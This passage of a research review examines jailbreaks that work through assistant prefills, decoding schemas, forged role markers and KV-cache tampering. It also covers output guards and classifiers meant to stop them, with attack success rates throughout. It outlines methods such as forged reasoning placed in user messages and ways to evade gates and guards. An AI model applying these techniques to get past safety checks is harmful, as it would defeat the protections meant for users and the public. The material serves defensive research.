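Nobody has yet reported an attack designed to defeat J-Anchor. Yang and colleagues optimised adversarial prompts against the undefended Qwen3.5-4B, then tried the same prompts on the defended model. When the prompts were combined with 500-token prefixes, J-Anchor reduced the success rate of those from GCG, a gradient-based search, from 92% to 7%. For prompts from PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request until it works, the rate fell from 92% to 12%. Without a prefix, PAIR's prompts still worked 21% of the time.

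Crescendo comes closer to an adaptive attack. It leads up to the harmful request over several turns and adjusts to the replies, including those of the defended model. Followed by a 500-token prefix, it succeeded in 14 of 100 conversations. The gate stayed shut in only 16 conversations, but these included 13 of the 14 successes. An attacker who knew about the gate would presumably look for wording that keeps the scores at the header low. This would not require changing the prefix, and so far it looks like the most promising way around the defence.

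### Classifiers that read the reply

An output classifier, or guard, is usually a separate model that checks what the main model writes. A filter that reads only the prompt can catch a simple prefill attack, because the request is openly harmful and the prefix doesn't change it. Checking the reply matters more when the request looks innocent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers, invited by Anthropic, who scattered a harmful question through computer code and had the model reassemble it. The harm became easier to recognise once the model began to answer.

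Zhang and colleagues tested several guard models on prefill attacks. The two strongest were Llama Guard 4, which detected 91% to 95% of cases when given 500 tokens of harmful text, and Granite Guardian, which detected 96% to almost 100%. A short agreeing prefix contains much less evidence of harm, so a guard has to classify the reply as the model generates it.

*FreoStream* (2026) defines a streaming guard as one that classifies each new token from the request and the reply so far, and blocks the reply at the first unsafe token. Because the guard has no access to later tokens, it may stop a harmless answer on a sensitive subject or miss a jailbreak. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) lets the operator choose the number of harmful tokens, $k$, that must appear before the reply is stopped. A larger $k$ causes fewer false alarms but lets more harmful text through. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*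 (2025) adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard to predict whether likely continuations will be harmful, and reports more timely interventions than a comparable guard that tries to detect where harm begins.

A guard may also ignore the reply. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) tested a small guard on 332 pairs of replies to the same prompt, where only one reply in each pair turned harmful partway through. The guard flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe reply, which suggests that it was classifying the prompt. Almost 98% of the harmful replies in its training data were harmful from the first token, so training did little to make the guard use later tokens.

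Training on matched pairs improved the guard, and the released version averages the trained guard with the original. This version still misses 19.5% of harmful replies on six test sets and flags 14.3% of safe ones. Averaging raised overall accuracy but made the guard worse at detecting harm that starts mid-reply. The guard was trained only on final answers, so it may not recognise harmful material in a reasoning channel, where much of it appeared in Struppek and colleagues' attacks.

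By the time the alarm is raised, the user has already received any text generated since the harmful content began. Lenin and colleagues suggest holding back a short stretch of output for the most serious subjects. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that checks whole sentences and releases only those that pass.

Anthropic has published the most thorough test of a system for commercial use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which used separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply. It increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The 2026 version judges the reply together with the conversation. A probe inside the model checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. This adds only a small fraction of the compute that the first version did. Over a month of real traffic with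 Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of requests.

Attackers made about 198,000 attempts to break the newer classifier system over about 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness and no method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. At the older system's rate, the same number of attempts would have found about four weaknesses, so an improvement is plausible, but the comparison relies on very few discoveries. The classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Cunningham and colleagues do not report results for prefill attacks separately.

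### Who can switch the defences off

All the defences in this section depend on software or prompt text that surrounds the model. Someone who downloads the weights can leave these defences out, which takes less effort than undoing safety training through fine-tuning or abliteration. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of Any-Depth Alignment and recommend the method for services whose operator controls the software.

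*PGuard* (2026) presents a guard that scores each token inside the inference engine, in the same computation that predicts the next token. The application still chooses which checks to run and whether to stop, redirect or only report a flagged reply. On a hosted service, a customer can disable only the safeguards that the provider exposes as settings, such as Google's safety filters for Gemini.

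## Whether decoder state is a separate input channel

Some providers reject assistant prefixes, some ignore them, and others let the model continue them. These choices reflect a disagreement about what a prefix is. Some researchers regard decoder state as a separate input channel that needs its own permissions and checks. Others point out that the model receives a single sequence regardless of who wrote each part, so the model itself has to be safe. A third group either treats the harmful opening as a payload that the API field is one of several ways to deliver, or doesn't consider attackers who have the weights, because they can remove refusals anyway.

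### Four tests

"Channel" has no agreed definition here, so it helps to split the question. An input is separate from the user's message to the extent that it passes these tests:

1. Somebody other than the user can write to it.
2. The operator can grant or refuse access to it without changing what users may type.
3. A filter that reads only the user's message misses it.
4. The same content has a different effect there than in the user's message.

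| Input | Another writer? | Separate permission? | Missed by the filter? | Different effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User text | No | No | No | No (baseline) |
| Retrieved text | Yes, anyone who can edit the web page or email | Yes, the operator can disconnect the tool | Yes | Yes, usually weaker, unless it imitates another role |
| Assistant prefix | Only if an app sits between the user and the API | Yes, Anthropic withdrew it and kept user messages | Yes, but the filter still sees the request | Yes, much stronger on most open models |
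| Grammar | Only if an app sits between the user and the API | Yes, it has its own field | Yes | Yes, once the decoder forces its words into the reply |
| KV cache | Yes, an intruder or, with some shared caches, another customer | Yes, operators control access and sharing | Yes, but planted text first arrives as an ordinary prompt | Yes, it can change the reply while the visible text stays the same |

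Retrieved text is the usual route for prompt injection, and it passes the first test most clearly. It is dangerous because it can give a stranger's words the user's authority. When a customer sends a prefix directly to an API, the same customer normally writes both the question and the start of the model's response, so no stranger is involved. The prefix lets the customer write in a place where the model's training offers less resistance.

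An app can accidentally let its customers write the assistant's words, even though only the company was given permission to do so. Suppose a company's chat app stores each conversation in the customer's browser and forwards it to the API without checking it. The company meant to let customers ask questions, but a customer who edits the stored history can also change what the assistant appears to have said.

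A provider can also let clients control only part of the decoder state. Clients of Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, could supply an answer prefix but had no reasoning field to edit.

### The same words in two places

The fourth test requires an experiment that moves a text from one position to another and changes as little else as possible. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for phrases they would use to begin a helpful answer, then inserted the harmful goal into one of them. They put the result either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the reply.

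They highlight a difference between 69% and 2% on Llama-3-8B, but the 69% matches the figure in their full results for a different version of the attack, which also replaces the harmful question with a neutral request to write coherent text. The next table gives attack success rates (%) for the version that leaves the question in place, so that only the position changes.

| Model and test set | End of the user's message | Start of the reply |
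|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MaliciousInstruct | 2 | 48 |
| Llama-3-8B, AdvBench | 1 | 52 |
| GPT-3.5, MaliciousInstruct | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5, AdvBench | 1 | 2 |

The effect on Llama is still large, but on GPT-3.5 it almost disappears. Wang, Chen and colleagues suspect that a content filter was checking the question, because success on MaliciousInstruct rose to 53% when they replaced the question. In *Prefill-Based Jailbreak* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025), one fixed prefix worked on GPT-3.5 for 91% of AdvBench requests. Different model versions, filters or judges could explain the difference between the two papers' GPT-3.5 results.

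On a commercial service, moving a text to a new position can change its effect only because a filter no longer checks it. Zhang and colleagues found that about 94% of GPT-4o's replies to direct AdvBench requests were short stock refusals, which they attribute to an external filter that replaced the model's own output. Part of a schema attack's success on GPT-4o may therefore come from avoiding that filter.

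Researchers can test open models without filters by running the models themselves. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models from 13 families. They had another model rewrite each harmful request as the start of a chain of reasoning, and placed this text just before or just after the markers that open the assistant's turn. For models that reasoned before answering, the text raised the average attack success rate by 2.8 percentage points when placed before the markers and 34.6 points when placed after them. For the other models, the increases were 5.0 and 41.4 points.

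For reasoning models, much of this increase was in the reasoning. Across nine models on SorryBench, moving the text into the reply raised the share of harmful reasoning from 6.7% to 26.0% and the share of harmful final answers from 8.5% to 16.6%. The judge sometimes flagged reasoning that merely discussed a harmful request before refusing it, so the figures for final answers are probably more reliable.

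To get past a model's refusals, an attacker needs both access to the assistant field and text there that leads towards an answer. Li, Hu and colleagues compared a fixed agreeing opening in that field with two controls on six commercial models. The agreeing opening worked for 4.0% to 91.0% of requests. Irrelevant text in the same field worked for 1.2% to 7.9%, and asking for an agreeing opening in the user's message worked for at most 1.2%.

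### Position or role?

Moving text into the reply puts it in the assistant's role and also immediately before the first word the model writes. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B attended more to the text in the reply in every layer, although the difference in the first layer was negligible. In one layer it attended about 40 times as much. But models often attend strongly to recent tokens, so this could be an effect of distance rather than role.

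Li, Zhen and colleagues offer a proof that rests on distance. Let $U$ be the user's request, $A$ the attack text and $S$ the markers that open the assistant's turn. The two inputs are

$$U \oplus A \oplus S \qquad \text{and} \qquad U \oplus S \oplus A$$

where $\oplus$ joins texts. They assume that nearly all attention goes to the last few tokens. The attention output is then close to the values stored for $S$ in the first case and for $A$ in the second, and the values for $A$ are more harmful. The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, which is too strong. It would also mean that, with no attack, the model took almost everything from the markers and almost nothing from the question. A model can still answer because the markers' stored values carry information about the text before them, but this would apply to attack text in the user's message too.

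A position effect is also weak evidence of a separate channel. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) reports that attack success rates change when an optimised string moves from the end of the user's message to the beginning. This doesn't establish a separate channel, because the user can write in both positions with the same permission and a filter can read both.

Tests that keep the text in place and change its role labels give better evidence for the effect of roles. In ChatInject, forged role markers made the same hidden conversation almost seven times as effective on InjecAgent. Li, Zhen and colleagues found a similar effect in DeepSeek V3.2. Without any attack text, AdvBench requests produced harmful output 1.7% of the time through its chat interface and 40.6% through its interface for filling gaps in a text. The interfaces may differ in other ways, but the model's refusals seem to depend heavily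 on whether the input looks like a chat.

### The authority of an earlier assistant message

Developers train models to treat roles differently. Without such training, every input carries full authority. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares this to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, without restrictions. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed an instruction hierarchy, which defines whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict.

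*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives a formal version. Each message has a content and a privilege level, in the order

$$\text{system} \succ \text{user} \succ \text{history} \succ \text{tool}$$

Conversation history therefore ranks below the user's current message and above tool output. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also treats dialogue history as a lower-priority input. Under these rules, a system prompt should override a forged assistant message that proposes something the prompt forbids.

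But the hierarchy's order applies only when instructions conflict, and a prefix need not contain an instruction. The formal version separates a message's content from the instruction it implies, and the prefix "Argentina" implies none, so there is no conflict to resolve. A model could therefore apply the hierarchy correctly to every instruction it receives and still continue a reply that someone else began. An unfinished reply also doesn't fit neatly under "history".

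OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has a similar gap. In the first version, OpenAI (2024) defined assistant messages as "sampled from the language model". An assistant prefix doesn't fit that definition because the client wrote it. A later clause, which OpenAI quotes in describing a test set for the Spec, directs the assistant to follow applicable system, developer and user instructions, but doesn't list assistant messages. *Our approach to the model spec* likewise gives OpenAI, developers and users as examples of sources of instructions.

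On this reading, a prefix cannot authorise anything. The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) says the model should obey users and developers except in categories that require a refusal or a safe completion. If a user isn't allowed an answer, writing its first words in the assistant's place shouldn't change that. The success of prefill attacks shows that many models don't follow this rule.

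*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) bases an instruction's privilege on how much the system's designer trusts its source. The source of a prefill is the client, regardless of its label. The model can't apply this rule reliably because its input doesn't record who wrote each part. The service could keep such a record, as Anthropic does for Claude's reasoning by using signed blocks. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) treats correct labels as a security requirement because training gives text with a privileged label more influence. When an API accepts a prefill, it deliberately labels the client's text as the assistant's.

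### When user text passes for the model's own

Correct role markers help only if the model relies on them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models infer who is speaking mainly from how a text sounds. They wrapped the same web passages in the markers for five roles (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool) and trained a probe to identify the role from the model's internal state. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

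They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with the open model GPT-OSS-20B. On average, the probe gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct markers, 83% without any markers, and 85% when the whole conversation was marked as user text. Across four open models, the probe still gave user-style text inside tool markers a 76% to 88% probability of being user text.

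The attack exploits this confusion. The attacker gives another model examples of the target's reasoning, has it write fake reasoning in the same style that justifies answering the harmful request, and puts the result in an ordinary user message. On 313 StrongREJECT requests, this worked more than 80% of the time on both GPT-OSS models and o4-mini, and 17% to 52% of the time on three GPT-5 models. Direct requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time.

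The quality of the argument made little difference to the success rate. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% and 63%). When a model rewrote the forgeries with the same argument but without their original style, success fell from 61% to 10%. Success also rose with the probe's score, from 9% for the forgeries that looked least like reasoning to 90% for those that looked most like it.

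This is strong evidence that style matters, though rewriting a forgery may change more than its apparent role. All six models in the attack experiment came from OpenAI, so other families may respond differently. The probe tests covered only open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

This result seems to contradict Li, Zhen and colleagues, who found that reasoning-like text had very little effect in the user's message. Both studies included the two GPT-OSS models. The most likely explanation is that Li, Zhen and colleagues' imitation was less convincing, because they did not adapt the text to the target model. Position may matter less when the imitation is convincing. On GPT-OSS-120B, the tailored prefix that Struppek and colleagues put in the real reasoning channel reached 92.2%, not far above what Ye and colleagues achieved from the user's message. This comparison is rough because the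 test sets and judges differed.

Putting text in the real reasoning field isn't enough either. Brůna and colleagues inserted a plan into DeepSeek's reasoning field, but it had no effect without an answer prefix, and nothing suggests that the plan resembled DeepSeek's own reasoning.

### Safety from any state

These results help the view that the model sees only one sequence. By the equivalence principle, a model continues the same tokens in the same way whoever supplied them. If user text can also pass for the model's reasoning, closing the assistant field cannot guarantee safety. On this view, a developer should aim for

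$$P_M(\text{harm} \mid s) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every state } s$$

where $\epsilon$ is some small acceptable risk. This protects against routes that nobody has thought of yet, and it is the only protection that stays with a model after someone downloads it.

The experiments with moved text don't refute this, because moving the text changes the sequence, and a model that sees one sequence can still learn to treat text after the assistant marker differently. The experiments do show how far most models are from the goal. Li, Zhen and colleagues' attack raised Gemini 3 Flash's rate on AdvBench from 0.8% to 83.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's only from 1.9% to 3.5%. The Claude result suggests that a service can come close to the goal on this kind of attack, though the service's safeguards may be partly responsible. GPT-5.2 stayed at 0.2%, which is weak evidence about the model if OpenAI's endpoint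 ignored the prefix.

A model cannot be expected to behave safely from every state if the state includes decoding constraints. If a schema allows only four answers and none of them is a refusal, the probability of refusing is zero, whatever the model's weights. The model could deliberately choose a wrong answer, but it cannot refuse. A corrupted cache creates a similar problem, because it may no longer contain the information that would have led the model to refuse. The goal is reasonable for token sequences that still allow a safe continuation, but other states need safeguards outside the model.

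### Separate surfaces with their own checks

One argument for separate permissions is that an operator can reject a prefix, restrict schemas or stop sharing caches with little effect on ordinary users. These changes are much cheaper than retraining a model, and they work at once. Li, Hu and colleagues stress that earlier research concentrated on the user's prompt and neglected the prefill feature, and Zhang and colleagues make the same criticism about grammars. Hossain and colleagues argue that the KV cache is a separate boundary because an attacker can change it without altering the prompt or the weights. The attacks they consider involve compromised software and badly configured shared systems.

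The large effect of moving text into the reply supports this view for most open models. Defenders can also use the start of the reply. In *ShallowDefend*, forcing the model to begin with a decision to refuse made the reply safe every time, even before the model had been trained. An operator who uses this defense has to keep clients from overwriting the opening.

But separate permissions do not imply separate checks. Li, Hu and colleagues combined a fixed prefix with ReNeLLM, a method that rewrites the user's request and hides it in an invented scenario. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rewritten request alone worked 37.7% of the time and the prefix alone 12.1%. If the two had succeeded independently, at least one would have worked for

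$$1 - (1 - 0.377)(1 - 0.121) \approx 0.452$$

or 45% of requests. Together they reached 72.7%. A tester who measured each surface alone would have underestimated the risk. Zhang and colleagues' divided schema attack points the same way. They call for defences that cover the prompt and the grammar together, although their own joint check missed most attempts.

The surfaces are also less distinct inside the model than in the API. Ye and colleagues' forgeries do not use the assistant field, so banning prefills would not affect them.

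### Payload and delivery

Separating the payload from its delivery avoids counting the same weakness several times. A client can place "Argentina" at the start of a reply through the assistant field or a schema. A check on the assembled sequence would cover both routes, but banning one would leave the other open. Brůna and colleagues say the serving software is responsible for preventing attackers from controlling the context.

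Separating the payload from its delivery works well when different routes produce the same tokens. It works less well for forged turns, because their delivery adds a closing marker and a new user message, which the model also reads. This may partly explain why a forged opening failed on Llama-3.1-8B when an open prefix usually worked. A flipped bit in the cache involves no harmful text that could be called a payload.

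The argument for leaving out attackers who have the weights is simpler. Security analysis usually ignores attackers who already have everything the attack would give them. Someone with the weights can permanently remove a model's refusals, so a defence against prefills would do little to stop them. Removing refusals this way also worked better than the best general prefix in Struppek and colleagues' five-attempt tests.

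Users who run an open-weight model on a private computer can edit its weights, which is a good reason not to expect much from prefill defences there. This reason doesn't apply to customers of a company that hosts the model. They can't edit the weights, but the company's API may let them write the start of a reply.

### How the answer changes with access

A person who can only type into a chat window has no direct access to decoder state. The assistant field and the schema are separate inputs that the service does not let them set. The remaining risk is that their message imitates these inputs, which the model or a message filter has to handle.

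The distinction is most useful when the client uses an API. The provider can decide what the client may write in each field and can check all the fields together. A developer who builds an app on the API has to make the same decisions for the app's users.

Someone who controls the inference software can ignore all such permissions. Struppek and colleagues note that closed models typically rely on external defences, while open-weight models depend mainly on internal ones. When the user is also the operator, a prefix is just another part of the sequence, and the model's training is the only defence. That person can also remove the training if they have the weights.

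People who run a model only for themselves gain little by corrupting its KV cache, since they can already write any text they like. On a server shared by many customers, however, an intruder or another customer may be able to corrupt the cache and change the reply a victim receives without writing any of the victim's conversation. This attack is closer to ordinary prompt injection than a prefill is, because the victim is someone other than the attacker.
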